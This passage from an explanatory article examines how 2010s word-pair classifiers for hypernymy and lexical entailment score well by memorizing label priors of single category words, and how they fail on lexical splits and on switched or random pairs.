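# Shortcut learning in word-pair classifiers: label priors of single words and failure on switched and random pairs

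## What is a word-pair classifier supposed to learn?

A word-pair classifier is a program that decides whether a certain relation holds between two words. The most studied relation is hypernymy, which links a specific word to a more general word that covers it. In the pair (dog, animal), "animal" is the hypernym and "dog" is the hyponym. A hypernymy classifier should accept (dog, animal) and reject (car, animal). Since the second word is the same in both pairs, the classifier must use the first word to get both right. Classifiers built in the 2010s often accepted both because they had learned a simpler rule based only on the word "animal".

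In a true pair (x, y), y is the hypernym of x. A category word is a word, such as "animal", that often comes second in true pairs.

### The relations

Hypernymy is easy to confuse with other relations between words. "Dog" and "cat" are co-hyponyms, meaning they share a hypernym, but a dog is not a cat. "Wheel" is a meronym of "car", meaning it names a part of a car. Order also matters. Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms* that if a cat ran across the road, then an animal did, but the reverse doesn't follow. So the reversed pair (animal, cat) is a negative example, even though its words are closely related.

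Some datasets target lexical entailment, a broader relation that includes hypernymy and holds when one word implies another. Turney and Mohammad (2014), in *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment*, compare two definitions. Under the older one, x entails y if a sense of x implies a sense of y and x can replace y in some natural sentence, so that the new sentence implies the original. This excludes "glass" and "fragile", because a noun cannot replace an adjective. Under their own definition, x entails y if the relation that typically comes to mind between the two words carries an implication. Glass is typically fragile, so "glass" entails "fragile"; bequeathing requires an heir, so "bequeath" entails "heir". When Turney and Mohammad each labelled the same 100 pairs both ways, they found entailment in about half of them under their own definition and about a quarter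 under the older one. They agreed with each other on 81 pairs under their own definition and 89 under the older one.

Researchers wanted word-pair classifiers to help programs draw inferences from text. To infer "an animal attacked George" from "a dog bit George", a program needs the facts that a dog is an animal and that biting is a way of attacking. WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, holds many such facts, but *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016) notes that resources of this kind are expensive to develop and always have gaps. An older automatic method searched text for phrases like "animals such as dogs". *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) explains that this method finds a pair only if both words appear in the same sentence, which led researchers to methods that need only separate information about each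 word.

### From words to vectors

Those methods rest on the observation that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. To build a vector for "dog", a program goes through a large body of text and counts how often every other word appears near "dog", say within five words on either side. The result is a long row of numbers, one for each context word. Raw counts favour words like "the", which appear next to almost everything, so a common next step replaces each count with its positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI:

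PPMI(w, c) = max(0, log [P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c))])

Here P(w, c) is the share of all observations that combine word w with context c, P(w) is the share that include w, and P(c) is the share that include c. Suppose "dog" accounts for one observation in 1,000 and the context "bark" for one in 10,000. By chance, they would occur together once in 10 million observations. If they actually occur together once in a million, the ratio is 10 and the PPMI is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Pairs that occur together less often than chance predicts get a PPMI of zero.

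Such tables are huge and mostly empty: one that Turney and Mohammad used has 114,501 rows and 139,246 columns, and only about 1.2% of its cells are above zero. Compressing them helps. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) tried uncompressed PPMI rows, the same rows reduced to 500 numbers by singular value decomposition, and 500-number vectors from word2vec. Singular value decomposition finds the closest approximation of a table in fewer dimensions. Word2vec learns vectors by training to tell real word-context pairs from made-up ones. Researchers usually call short, dense vectors like these embeddings.

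The standard way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they have no contexts in common. It cannot identify hypernyms by itself, because it gives (dog, animal) and (animal, dog) the same value and co-hyponyms tend to score high too. On another symmetric measure, which Weeds and colleagues computed from Wikipedia, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" at 0.32, followed by "animal" at 0.29.

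Researchers therefore tried asymmetric scores, on the idea that a hyponym's contexts should be a subset of its hypernym's. Weeds and colleagues report that an early asymmetric score found the right direction for 71% of a set of WordNet pairs, which was not significantly better than guessing that the more frequent word is the more general one.

### What goes into the classifier

Supervised classifiers replace the hand-designed score with training. A researcher supplies pairs with yes-or-no labels, and the program adjusts its internal numbers to reproduce the labels as well as it can. The program takes one vector per pair, so the researcher has to combine the two words' vectors. Concat joins them end to end, so that in Turney and Mohammad's example (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) become (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6). Diff subtracts the vector of x from the vector of y, which here gives (3, 3, 3).

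Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012), in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, used concat after finding that subtraction worked less well. Their word vectors had 300 numbers, so each pair became 600 numbers. Diff loses some information because, as Weeds and colleagues observe, a zero in the difference can mean either that both words occur in a context equally often or that neither occurs in it. In their own tests on WordNet pairs, however, the two inputs picked out hypernyms about equally well, with accuracies of 0.75 for diff and 0.74 for concat.

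A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. A support vector machine places the boundary between positive and negative training examples so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. Its basic form is linear, but a kernel function allows curved boundaries. A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random sample of the data, and combines their predictions by vote.

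### How researchers score the answers

Suppose a test contains eight pairs, four of them true, and a classifier accepts three pairs, two of them rightly. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true, here 2/3. Recall is the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts, here 2/4. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

All of these measures depend on where the threshold is set, whereas average precision uses the whole ranking. It is the mean of the precisions at each true pair when the pairs are sorted from highest to lowest score. If the four true pairs among the eight land at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 6, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, and their mean is 0.77. Shwartz and colleagues mostly report this figure for the top 100 pairs. Mistakes near the top lower the score most, so a system can score well while ranking the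 bottom badly. Turney and Mohammad therefore also compute a second version that starts from the bottom and measures precision on the negative pairs.

### The label prior of a word

A word's label prior is the share of positive pairs among all training pairs with that word in a given slot. An invented training set of ten pairs shows how to compute it.

| Pair | Label | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
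| (dog, animal) | positive | hypernym |
| (cat, animal) | positive | hypernym |
| (horse, animal) | positive | hypernym |
| (salmon, animal) | positive | hypernym |
| (rifle, weapon) | positive | hypernym |
| (rifle, animal) | negative | switched |
| (animal, dog) | negative | reversed |
| (dog, cat) | negative | co-hyponyms |
| (car, wheel) | negative | whole and part |
| (oak, engine) | negative | random |

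"Animal" is the second word in five of the ten pairs. Four of those five are positive, so its label prior in that slot is 0.8. It is the first word in one pair, which is negative, so its prior in that slot is 0. Half of all the pairs are positive, so seeing "animal" as the second word raises the chance of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.8 without any information about the first word.

Only (rifle, animal) keeps the prior for "animal" below 1. It is a switched pair, a false pair that joins the x of one true pair to the y of another. The random pair (oak, engine), whose words are combined by chance, doesn't affect the prior for "animal". Without (rifle, animal), a rule that labels a pair true whenever its second word is "animal" or "weapon" gets all nine remaining pairs right. Levy and colleagues call it lexical memorization when a classifier learns that a specific word in a specific slot strongly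 indicates the label.

### How the datasets set the priors

Whether such a rule scores well on a real dataset depends largely on where the negative pairs come from. The table lists the main datasets of the period, with counts from Levy and colleagues for all but the Weeds set. The last column shows the F1 of a program that accepts every pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Positive | Main source of negatives | F1 if all accepted |
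|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 14,547 | 1,337 | co-hyponyms, parts, random nouns | 0.17 |
| LEDS (Baroni 2012) | 2,770 | 1,385 | shuffled and reversed positives | 0.67 |
| Weeds (WordNet) | 2,564 | 1,282 | reversed pairs, co-hyponyms | 0.67 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 | 880 | similar nouns that judges rejected | 0.46 |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 | 920 | relations without entailment, reversed pairs | 0.70 |
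| Levy 2014 | 12,602 | 945 | medical noun pairs without entailment | 0.14 |

Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, started from 200 concrete nouns in 17 classes such as birds, tools and vehicles. They paired each noun with its hypernyms, co-hyponyms and parts, with typical attributes and events that studies of hypernymy often leave out, and with random words. Each random word had roughly the same frequency as one of the true partners, and they kept it only if crowd workers unanimously judged it unrelated to the noun.

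In the version of BLESS that Levy and colleagues used, each of the 200 nouns has on average about seven positive pairs out of 73, so the first word is little help in predicting the label. The second word is more informative. Shwartz and colleagues counted 1,185 hypernym pairs in the portion of BLESS they used for testing, but only 129 different second words, or about nine pairs per word. A word like "animal" therefore recurs in positive pairs, and matching the random words on frequency does not ensure that it also appears in negative ones.

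Baroni and colleagues built their set, which later papers call LEDS (Lexical Entailment Data Set), differently. They extracted noun pairs from WordNet, dropped the 20 hypernyms with more than 180 hyponyms (mostly very abstract words like "entity"), and checked the rest by hand, which left 1,385 positive pairs such as (pope, leader). They made the negatives by reversing 33% of the positives and shuffling the words of the positives to produce the rest. Roller and Erk describe the negatives as shuffled pairs only, but reversed pairs affect the priors differently. Shuffling can put "leader" back in the second slot with a negative label, which lowers its prior there. Reversing produces (leader, pope), which leaves the prior of "leader" in the second slot unchanged and gives "pope" a negative example there. If the shuffling kept every word in its slot, a hypernym with three positive pairs would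 appear in about two negative ones, for a prior of roughly 0.6. That still favours a positive label, though much less than in BLESS.

Weeds and colleagues tried to remove this bias entirely. They wanted equal numbers of positives and negatives, negatives whose words are as similar as those of the positives, and no benefit to a classifier from learning that a word is near the top of the hierarchy. In their WordNet dataset for hypernymy, half of the pairs are true pairs, a quarter are reversed pairs, and a quarter are co-hyponyms. No word appears more than once in the same slot, so a word in a test pair never fills that slot in training and has no label prior there. It may still have appeared in the other slot.

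The remaining sets deal with lexical entailment in the broad sense. Lili Kotlerman and colleagues introduced the Kotlerman set in 2010. It consists of similar nouns that human judges labelled under the substitution test, and a few of its words recur in many pairs. Turney and Mohammad began with crowdsourced examples of 79 relations and labelled whole relations as entailing or not, so every pair inherited the label of its relation. They then added each pair in reverse order and deleted negatives at random until the two classes were equal in size. For one-way relations, the reversed copies strengthen the priors. For example, "flower" is positive after "tulip" and negative before it. Levy and colleagues put the share of positives in this set with a relation other than hypernymy at 77%. The Levy 2014 set comes from Omer Levy's earlier project on medical text, in which annotators judged whether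 one complete statement implied another. The noun pairs inherited those judgements. Many words in the set entail "symptom", its counterpart to "animal".

Dataset sizes vary between papers because researchers filtered the data differently. Turney and Mohammad report 2,308 pairs for their own dataset and 3,772 for Kotlerman's, both well above the counts in the table.

The mix of labels also affects how to interpret a score. A program that rejects every pair is right on 91% of BLESS, so accuracy is close to useless there. F1 avoids this problem, but a program that accepts every pair still gets an F1 that rises with the share of positives. That program scores above 0.65 on the Turney set, whereas an F1 of 0.65 would be remarkable on the medical pairs.

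## How can a classifier score well by looking at only one word?

A classifier that has learned the label prior of "animal" can use it whenever the word appears again in the test, without knowing what an animal is. In 2014 and 2015, three groups of researchers examined how much this contributed to classifiers' high scores. They used only ordinary test pairs from the standard datasets and withheld information from the classifier to see whether its score fell.

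### Random numbers in place of word vectors

Weeds and colleagues drew a balanced set of 1,976 pairs from BLESS. Most of the hypernym pairs were positives, while the negatives were the remaining hypernym pairs in reverse order, plus co-hyponym, part-whole and random pairs. Linear support vector machines trained on vectors from Wikipedia classified over 95% of the pairs correctly. The researchers then replaced each word's Wikipedia vector with 1,000 random numbers and retrained the classifiers, and the results were not significantly different.

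If each word has its own fixed random vector, the vector identifies the word but contains no information about its meaning. Any two random vectors of 1,000 numbers are almost at right angles to each other, so a linear classifier can raise its score for "animal" with little effect on its score for "wheel". On BLESS, learning which words tend to occur in true pairs was enough to reach about 95% accuracy.

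Weeds and colleagues then removed every pair from the training data that shared a word with the test data. Classifiers using random vectors got at most 52% right on this dataset and all their others. Wikipedia vectors still helped, but the best classifier on BLESS fell to 75%. Some of that drop probably comes from the smaller training set. If (robin, bird) is in the test data, every other pair with "bird" has to be removed from the training data, and BLESS has only 200 nouns.

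Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, found a similar drop. They sorted BLESS pairs into hypernyms, co-hyponyms, parts and random pairs, a task on which always answering "random" gives an accuracy of 0.46. A classifier using concat reached 0.98 when test words could also occur in training, and 0.76 when they could not. They took this to mean that it was memorizing words instead of learning the relation. A classifier using diff fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, so anyone who ran just the easier test would have chosen concat, which did worse on unseen words. But the two classifiers also differed in type. The one using concat was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and the one using diff was logistic regression, which is linear. The concat classifier may have memorized more because it was more flexible.

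### Leaving out the first word

In these experiments the classifier received an input for each word, so the results don't show which position in the pair mattered. Weeds and colleagues therefore also trained a support vector machine on only the vector of y, the second word. This classifier must give (dog, animal) and (car, animal) the same label, so its score can't come from the relation between the words.

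On BLESS, with shared words removed, the one-word classifier had the highest accuracy of all the classifiers tested, at 0.75. Diff was effectively tied with it at 0.74, and concat got only 0.68. Concat's input is the one-word classifier's input plus the vector of x, so the extra numbers apparently lowered accuracy with so little training data.

On the WordNet pairs, the one-word classifier scored 0.69 and diff scored 0.75. Label priors can't explain the 0.69, because no word repeats in the same slot of that dataset. Weeds and colleagues suggest that general words share certain contexts whatever their topic, which would let a classifier recognize a general word it has never seen. Even a crude measure of generality gives an accuracy of 0.65 on these pairs, using a rule that accepts a pair whenever its second word occurs in more than a certain number of different contexts.

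A classifier can do fairly well on the WordNet set by checking only whether the second word, y, is general. The negatives are reversed pairs and co-hyponyms, in which the second word is usually specific. The set has no negatives like (car, animal), where the second word is general.

How well a classifier can score from one word also depends on the relation. On another WordNet set, the task was to tell co-hyponyms from hypernym pairs in either order. The one-word classifier scored 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.68 for a classifier that adds the two words' vectors.

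Researchers still use tests that hide part of the input. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used fake news corpus. It includes a test on metadata alone and treats success on that test as a reason to examine the benchmark.

### Only the name of the second word

Levy and colleagues went further and removed the vector of y as well, which left only the identity of the word. Their input is a row of numbers with one position for each word that can come second. For (dog, animal), the position for "animal" holds a 1 and all the others hold a 0. In a linear classifier, every weight but one therefore drops out:

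score(x, animal) = w(animal) + b

Here b is a constant that is the same for all pairs. Since x doesn't appear in the formula, training can only find a good weight for each second word. Logistic regression fits the training data most closely when the predicted probability for each word equals its label prior. "Animal" had a prior of 0.8 in the invented training set of ten pairs, which corresponds to a score of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A score above zero means yes, so the classifier accepts every pair that ends in "animal", including (rifle, animal). In practice, researchers penalize large weights, which pulls the estimates for rare words towards a common value. A word that never came second in training has a weight of zero, so the answer depends on b alone.

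Levy and colleagues split each dataset at random into 70% for training, 5% for tuning and 25% for testing, so the same words could appear in all three. They then added word vectors to the input and compared the best F1 with and without them.

| Dataset | Identity of y only | Word vectors added | Accepting every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.17 |
| LEDS (Baroni 2012) | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.67 |
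| Turney 2014 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.70 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.46 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.14 |

On BLESS, a classifier given only the identity of the second word scores 0.960, and adding word vectors does not improve the score. It can do this because the same category words recur across pairs. Baroni and Lenci chose an average of about 12 nouns per class, and nouns in the same class share many hypernyms. For example, "bird" and "animal" are hypernyms of both "crow" and "robin". As a result, each second word appears in about nine positive pairs on average, according to a count by Shwartz and colleagues.

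Suppose a category word has nine positive pairs and one of them is in the test set. Each of the other eight has a 30% chance of being left out of the training set, so the chance that all eight are left out is 0.3⁸, less than one in 10,000. The classifier was therefore almost certainly trained on the word with a positive label. Negative pairs also contribute, because a word like "wheel" can come second as a part of several vehicles and has a prior close to zero.

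Knowing which word y is helps much less on LEDS, and word vectors raise the score by 16 points. Roller and colleagues counted 1,016 different hypernyms in its 1,385 positive pairs, so a typical hypernym appears in only one or two of them, and the shuffled negatives lower its prior further.

### Keeping training words out of the test

Levy and colleagues next used a lexical split. They randomly divided the vocabulary into training words and test words, then put pairs of training words in the training set and pairs of test words in the test set. They discarded the mixed pairs, which made up about half of every dataset. If the vocabulary divides evenly, only about a quarter of the pairs remain for training, compared with 70% under the random split. Later researchers disputed how much of the drop in scores came from this loss of data.

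Under a lexical split, the identity of y is useless to the classifier because y does not appear in the training data. The vector of y can still help if category words have similar vectors. Levy and colleagues compared a classifier that uses only this vector with the best of their supervised methods and with the cosine similarity between x and y.

| Dataset | Only the vector of y | Best supervised method | Cosine | Accepting every pair |
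|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.197 | 0.19 |
| LEDS (Baroni 2012) | 0.663 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.66 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.649 | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.68 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.375 | 0.408 | 0.461 | 0.47 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.14 |

On four of the five datasets, the best method is less than 5 points ahead of the classifier that never sees x. On the medical pairs (Levy 2014) the gap is zero, presumably because the one-word classifier was the best method. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers ignore most of the information in x. They tested this separately by measuring match error, the share of switched pairs that a classifier wrongly accepts.

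### How much do these scores prove?

A small gap between two classifiers means little if neither has learned anything. The last column of each table is a check on this. It doesn't come from Levy and colleagues but follows from p, the share of positive pairs. A program that accepts every pair has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so that

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the Kotlerman set, 880 of 2,940 pairs are positive, which gives p = 0.30 and an F1 of 0.46. A random split barely changes p, so the table for that split uses the p of each whole dataset. A lexical split can shift p, because some words occur in far more positive pairs than others. The figures for the lexical split use the ratios of positive to negative pairs that *How Well Can We Predict Hypernyms from Word Embeddings?* (Sanchez Carmona and Riedel, 2017) lists for the data of Levy and colleagues. These figures differ from the whole-dataset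 figures by at most about two and a half points, though p may be slightly different in the test pairs alone.

Accepting everything is also the best that a program without any information can do on this measure, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved. Suppose that a test has n pairs, a of them true, and a program accepts c pairs blindly. It can expect to be right on c · a/n of them, so its expected F1 is

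2c · (a/n) / (a + c)

This keeps rising as c grows, until the program accepts all n pairs.

Several of the results are weak by this standard. The classifier given only the name of y falls short of it on LEDS, Turney and Kotlerman. Under the lexical split, every score on Kotlerman is below it, and on Turney the best method beats it by less than 2 points. The small gaps between classifiers on those two datasets are little evidence that classifiers ignore x, since they could equally arise if neither classifier learned much. On LEDS, the classifier given only y does no better than accepting everything, while the best method scores 11 points higher. The F1 evidence for the one-word shortcut therefore comes from BLESS and the medical pairs, where a classifier given only the vector of y scores far above the floor and close or equal to the best method.

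Some of the cosine results look doubtful too. Levy and colleagues point out that the cosine beats every supervised method on two of the five datasets. On one of these, Kotlerman, its F1 of 0.461 is the same as that of accepting every pair. They had tuned the cosine threshold on validation data, presumably for F1. If cosines carry no information about the label, the proof by Lipton and colleagues implies that the best threshold accepts every pair, and something close to that may have happened here. On BLESS, the cosine's F1 of 0.197 is just as close to that of accepting every pair.

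However, a classifier that scores below the floor may still have learned something. If a share p of the pairs are positive, a program that accepts a share q of the pairs at random has an expected F1 of roughly 2pq/(p + q). On Kotlerman, accepting 30% of the pairs at random gives 0.30, well below the 0.46 for accepting them all. A classifier trained to get as many labels right as possible will reject most pairs when positives are rare, which lowers its recall. The F1 of 0.346 on Kotlerman from the name of y alone could therefore reflect a little real information.

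Sanchez Carmona and Riedel, who had already pointed out that accepting every pair gives an F1 of 66% on balanced data, also used a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. They trained new classifiers on balanced samples of 400 pairs from each dataset and measured how often a classifier scores a random true pair above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.92 on LEDS, 0.85 on BLESS, 0.70 on the medical pairs, 0.65 on Turney and 0.54 on Kotlerman. They were therefore barely better than guessing on Kotlerman, at least with samples this small, and moderately better on Turney. On the medical pairs, accuracy was only 0.52 despite the better ranking, and Sanchez Carmona and Riedel think the way they set the thresholds may be the problem. They didn't test a classifier that sees only y, so we can't tell from their figures which word the information came from.

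LEDS has the highest figure, but its classifiers may not have compared the two words. A rule that judges only whether each word is general or specific, and always judges correctly, would accept all the true pairs and reject the reversed ones, which make up a third of the negatives. It would also accept the shuffled pairs, if the shuffling kept every word in its slot. Its precision would then be 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6, and its F1 would be 0.75. The best supervised method under the lexical split scored only slightly higher, at 0.774. Most of its lead over the one-word classifier could therefore come from a better estimate of how general each word is, without any check on whether the two are related.

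## What happens when the test contains switched or random pairs?

Hiding a word from a classifier shows how well it can do without that word. Researchers can also keep the classifier unchanged and add switched or random pairs to the test. A dog is still an animal and a rifle still isn't, but the added pairs change the share of true pairs among those that end in "animal".

Let P(true | x, y) be the probability that a given pair is true, which depends only on what the words mean. The share of true pairs among all pairs ending in y is an average of these probabilities over the first words:

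P(true | y) = Σₓ P(x | y) · P(true | x, y)

Here P(x | y) is how often x comes first in the pairs that end in y. Adding (car, animal) to a test changes P(x | animal), so the average on the left changes even though no pair's label does. A classifier that compares the two words still answers correctly, but one that relies on the second word has learned the average from the training data, which is wrong for the new test.

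In the invented training set of ten pairs, four of the five pairs ending in "animal" were true. Suppose a test contains those five pairs and 15 switched pairs that also end in "animal", such as (hammer, animal). Only four of the 20 test pairs are true. A rule that accepts every pair ending in "animal" still accepts all four, but its precision falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

### Match error

Levy and colleagues built their switched pairs systematically. They started from T⁺, the set of true pairs in the test data, and collected all the first words and all the second words that occur in it. They then combined every first word with every second word and removed the pairs that were already in T⁺:

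S = (T⁺ₓ × T⁺ᵧ) \ T⁺

If the true pairs are (banana, fruit), (dog, animal) and (rifle, weapon), the first words and second words can be combined in nine ways. Three of these are the true pairs, and the other six are switched pairs, such as (banana, animal). The number of switched pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of true pairs, so Levy and colleagues tested each classifier on a sample of them.

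A classifier that recognizes hypernymy should accept most of T⁺ but almost none of S, so its recall should be high and its match error near zero. Levy and colleagues plotted the two figures for every dataset and every combination of word vectors, input and classifier, and fitted a line through the points:

match error = 0.935 · recall

A classifier that accepts 80% of the true pairs therefore accepts about 75% of the switched ones. The test used a lexical split, so stored labels for words like "animal" can't explain these errors. The classifiers must have accepted unfamiliar words based on their vectors.

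A match error close to recall only suggests that a classifier relies on category words if the classifier also rejects ordinary negative pairs. A program that accepts 80% of all pairs at random would also have a recall and a match error of 0.8. On BLESS the classifier does reject ordinary negative pairs, since the best F1 there is far above what accepting every pair would give. On the Kotlerman set the classifiers hardly beat guessing on any measure, so their points would lie near the line whatever they had learned. The fitted line pools all five datasets, including the Kotlerman set.

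The small gap between 0.935 and 1 doesn't prove that the classifiers used x at all, either. A word like "animal" counts once in T⁺ for every true pair it ends, whereas in S each second word appears with nearly every first word, so common category words affect recall more than match error. A classifier that accepts common category words more readily than rare ones will therefore have a lower match error than recall, even if it ignores x.

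Some switched pairs happen to be true. If the test data include (crow, bird) and (dog, animal) but not (crow, animal), the procedure creates (crow, animal) and counts it as false. Levy and colleagues say only that the pairs in S are likely to be false. The real error rate is probably a little lower than the match error because of the accidentally true pairs, but they can't account for most of a figure so close to recall.

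### How precision falls

Precision depends on how many switched pairs the test contains. Suppose there are N true pairs and k switched pairs for each of them, and no other negatives. A classifier with recall r accepts rN true pairs and 0.935 · r · kN switched pairs, so

precision = rN / (rN + 0.935 · r · kN) = 1 / (1 + 0.935k)

Recall cancels out of the precision calculation, so a stricter classifier has the same precision as long as it stays on the fitted line. It accepts fewer switched pairs but also fewer true ones.

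The table compares this with a program that accepts every pair and so has a precision of 1/(1 + k). The middle column replaces the slope of 0.935 with 0.618, the slope Levy and colleagues found for two classifiers whose kernels take the similarity of x and y into account.

| Switched pairs per true pair | Precision, slope 0.935 | Precision, slope 0.618 | Accepting every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
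| 1 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

When a test has one switched pair for every ten true ones, a classifier that accepts every pair has a precision of 0.91. The precision is high only because there are so few switched pairs for the classifier to wrongly accept. With five switched pairs per true pair, more than four out of five pairs accepted by the same classifier are false.

F1 shows the same thing. At k = 1, a classifier with a recall of 0.8 has an F1 of 0.63, which is below the 0.67 it would get by accepting every pair on balanced data.

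Large values of k are realistic, because someone filling gaps in a resource like WordNet might try every noun in a list with every category word. Combining the 200 nouns in BLESS with the 129 second words that Shwartz and colleagues counted would give about 25,800 pairs, or roughly 21 switched pairs for each of the 1,185 true ones. At that ratio, the formula gives a precision of about 0.05. The estimate is rough because BLESS doesn't list every true hypernym and a single slope for all datasets may not suit this one.

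### Two experiments with switched pairs

Shwartz and colleagues tried a milder version on BLESS and kept the original test pairs. They trained logistic regression on concat to separate hypernym pairs from random noun pairs. They split the data randomly, with 90% for training and 10% for testing, so category words from the test could also occur in training. The classifier's average precision for the top 100 pairs was 0.995, so almost no random pair ranked near the top.

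They then replaced the second word of each hypernym pair in the test portion with one from another hypernym pair, as long as the result wasn't already in BLESS. This gave 139 switched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), which they added to the test as random pairs. The classifier accepted 121 of them, or 87%, and its average precision for the top 100 fell to 0.575.

The fall in average precision is more informative than the 121 errors because it doesn't depend on the classification threshold. The test portion contained about as many true pairs as switched ones, so if the two kinds had been in random order at the top of the ranking, the average precision would have been about 0.54. The classifier separated both kinds from ordinary random pairs but barely separated them from each other.

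The second words of the wrongly accepted pairs were mostly general words that also come second in many hypernym pairs, such as "animal", "object" and "vehicle". Some of these pairs may not be errors. A salmon is arguably an object, so accepting (salmon, object) would be right even if BLESS doesn't list the pair. Pairs like (rifle, animal) are clearly wrong, but Shwartz and colleagues don't report how many of the 139 pairs are debatable.

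For comparison, they ranked the same pairs with the best unsupervised measure for this task, which needs no training:

cosWeeds(x, y) = √(cos(x, y) · WeedsPrec(x, y))

WeedsPrec is the share of x's total context weight that comes from contexts in which y also occurs. Both factors in cosWeeds depend on the two words together. "Rifle" and "animal" have few contexts in common, so (rifle, animal) gets a low score however general "animal" is. The average precision of cosWeeds was 0.818 on the original test and 0.882 with the switched pairs added.

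The increase shouldn't count as an improvement, because new false pairs can't improve the order of the old pairs. They can push some true pairs below rank 100, and if those pairs had low precisions, the average over the remaining ones may rise. More importantly, the switched pairs did no visible damage. The classifier led by 18 points on the original test but trailed by 31 with 139 more pairs.

The same weakness appeared in a system that doesn't use word vectors as input. Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016), in *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations*, gave a random forest nine numbers per pair. Eight describe the words separately, four for each word: its frequency, the entropy of its contexts (a measure of how varied they are), and the average frequency and average entropy of its 1,000 most closely associated contexts. The ninth measures the overlap between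 the two words' top 1,000 contexts, giving more weight to shared contexts that rank high.

The system was trained on 9,600 pairs, divided equally between hypernyms, co-hyponyms and random pairs. In a test with only hypernyms and random pairs, it reached an F1 of 91.8%. A second test used 3,200 hypernym pairs and 3,200 switched versions of them, such as (apple, animal) and (dog, fruit). The system accepted many of the switched pairs as hypernyms, and up to 100% of them when they were made of exactly the words that had formed hypernym pairs in training.

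Santus and colleagues give that maximum without an average, so the typical error rate could be well below it. Still, the system accepted these pairs even though one of its features measured how similar the two words' contexts are. Such a feature doesn't help if training gives it too little weight. Nine features are also enough to tell many words apart. On BLESS pairs, the random forest had an F1 of 94.6%, while a support vector machine and logistic regression with the same nine features had 65.5%. On the WordNet pairs, where no word repeats in a slot, the three classifiers' F1 scores were within about two points of each other. Santus and colleagues suggest that the random forest is better at learning facts about individual words, which helps only when those words appear again.

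An earlier version with 13 features made the same kind of mistake on pairs like (dog, vehicle) and (car, animal), as Santus, Lenci and colleagues report in *ROOT13* (2016). Retraining with switched pairs reduced the problem in both versions.

### Ratings instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure a classifier is, or how close it came to accepting a false pair. Ratings give more detail. For the HyperLex dataset, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked native English speakers to what degree x is a type of y. At least ten people rated each of 2,616 pairs, and the scores run from 0 to 10. Vulić and colleagues then trained two linear regression models to predict the ratings from concat, one with ordinary least squares and the other with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

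| Pair | People | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (mammal, animal) | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |
| (rib, animal) | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| (plant, animal) | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| (fungus, plant) | 4.75 | 7.94 | 7.51 |
| (foot, plant) | 0.42 | 7.86 | 6.05 |

People's ratings of (mammal, animal) and (plant, animal) are almost ten points apart, but the ridge model's predictions for them differ by 0.04. Both models predict a rating of about 7 for all three pairs that end in "animal", as if they had learned a typical rating for "animal" and hardly adjusted it for the first word.

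Vulić and colleagues attribute this to lexical memorization. They picked these pairs to illustrate the effect, so the table can't show how common such errors are. The first word also seems to have some influence. The ridge model correctly rates (foot, plant) about a point and a half below (fungus, plant), but it still gives (foot, plant) 6.05 instead of 0.42.

*Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) uses HyperLex's lexical split to test how prone a model is to this problem, and gives (screen, animal) as an example of a pair that a classifier might wrongly accept. But Levy and colleagues found high match errors under a lexical split, so a model that scores well on one might still accept (screen, animal).

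### Random pairs

A program that searches open text for related words will mostly find unrelated pairs. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, tested how classifiers handle such pairs. They used diff as the input and covered nine relations, including several grammatical ones, such as the relation between a verb and its past tense.

When every test pair belonged to one of the nine relations, a single linear classifier identified the relation with an F1 of 0.93 for hypernyms, 0.97 for parts and 0.98 for events, which pair an object with something it does or undergoes. For the harder test, Vylomova and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation on two-thirds of the data, without random pairs. They tested it on the remaining third plus an equal number of random pairs. They made the random pairs by drawing words in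 proportion to their frequency in Wikipedia, forming all possible pairs of those words and taking a random sample.

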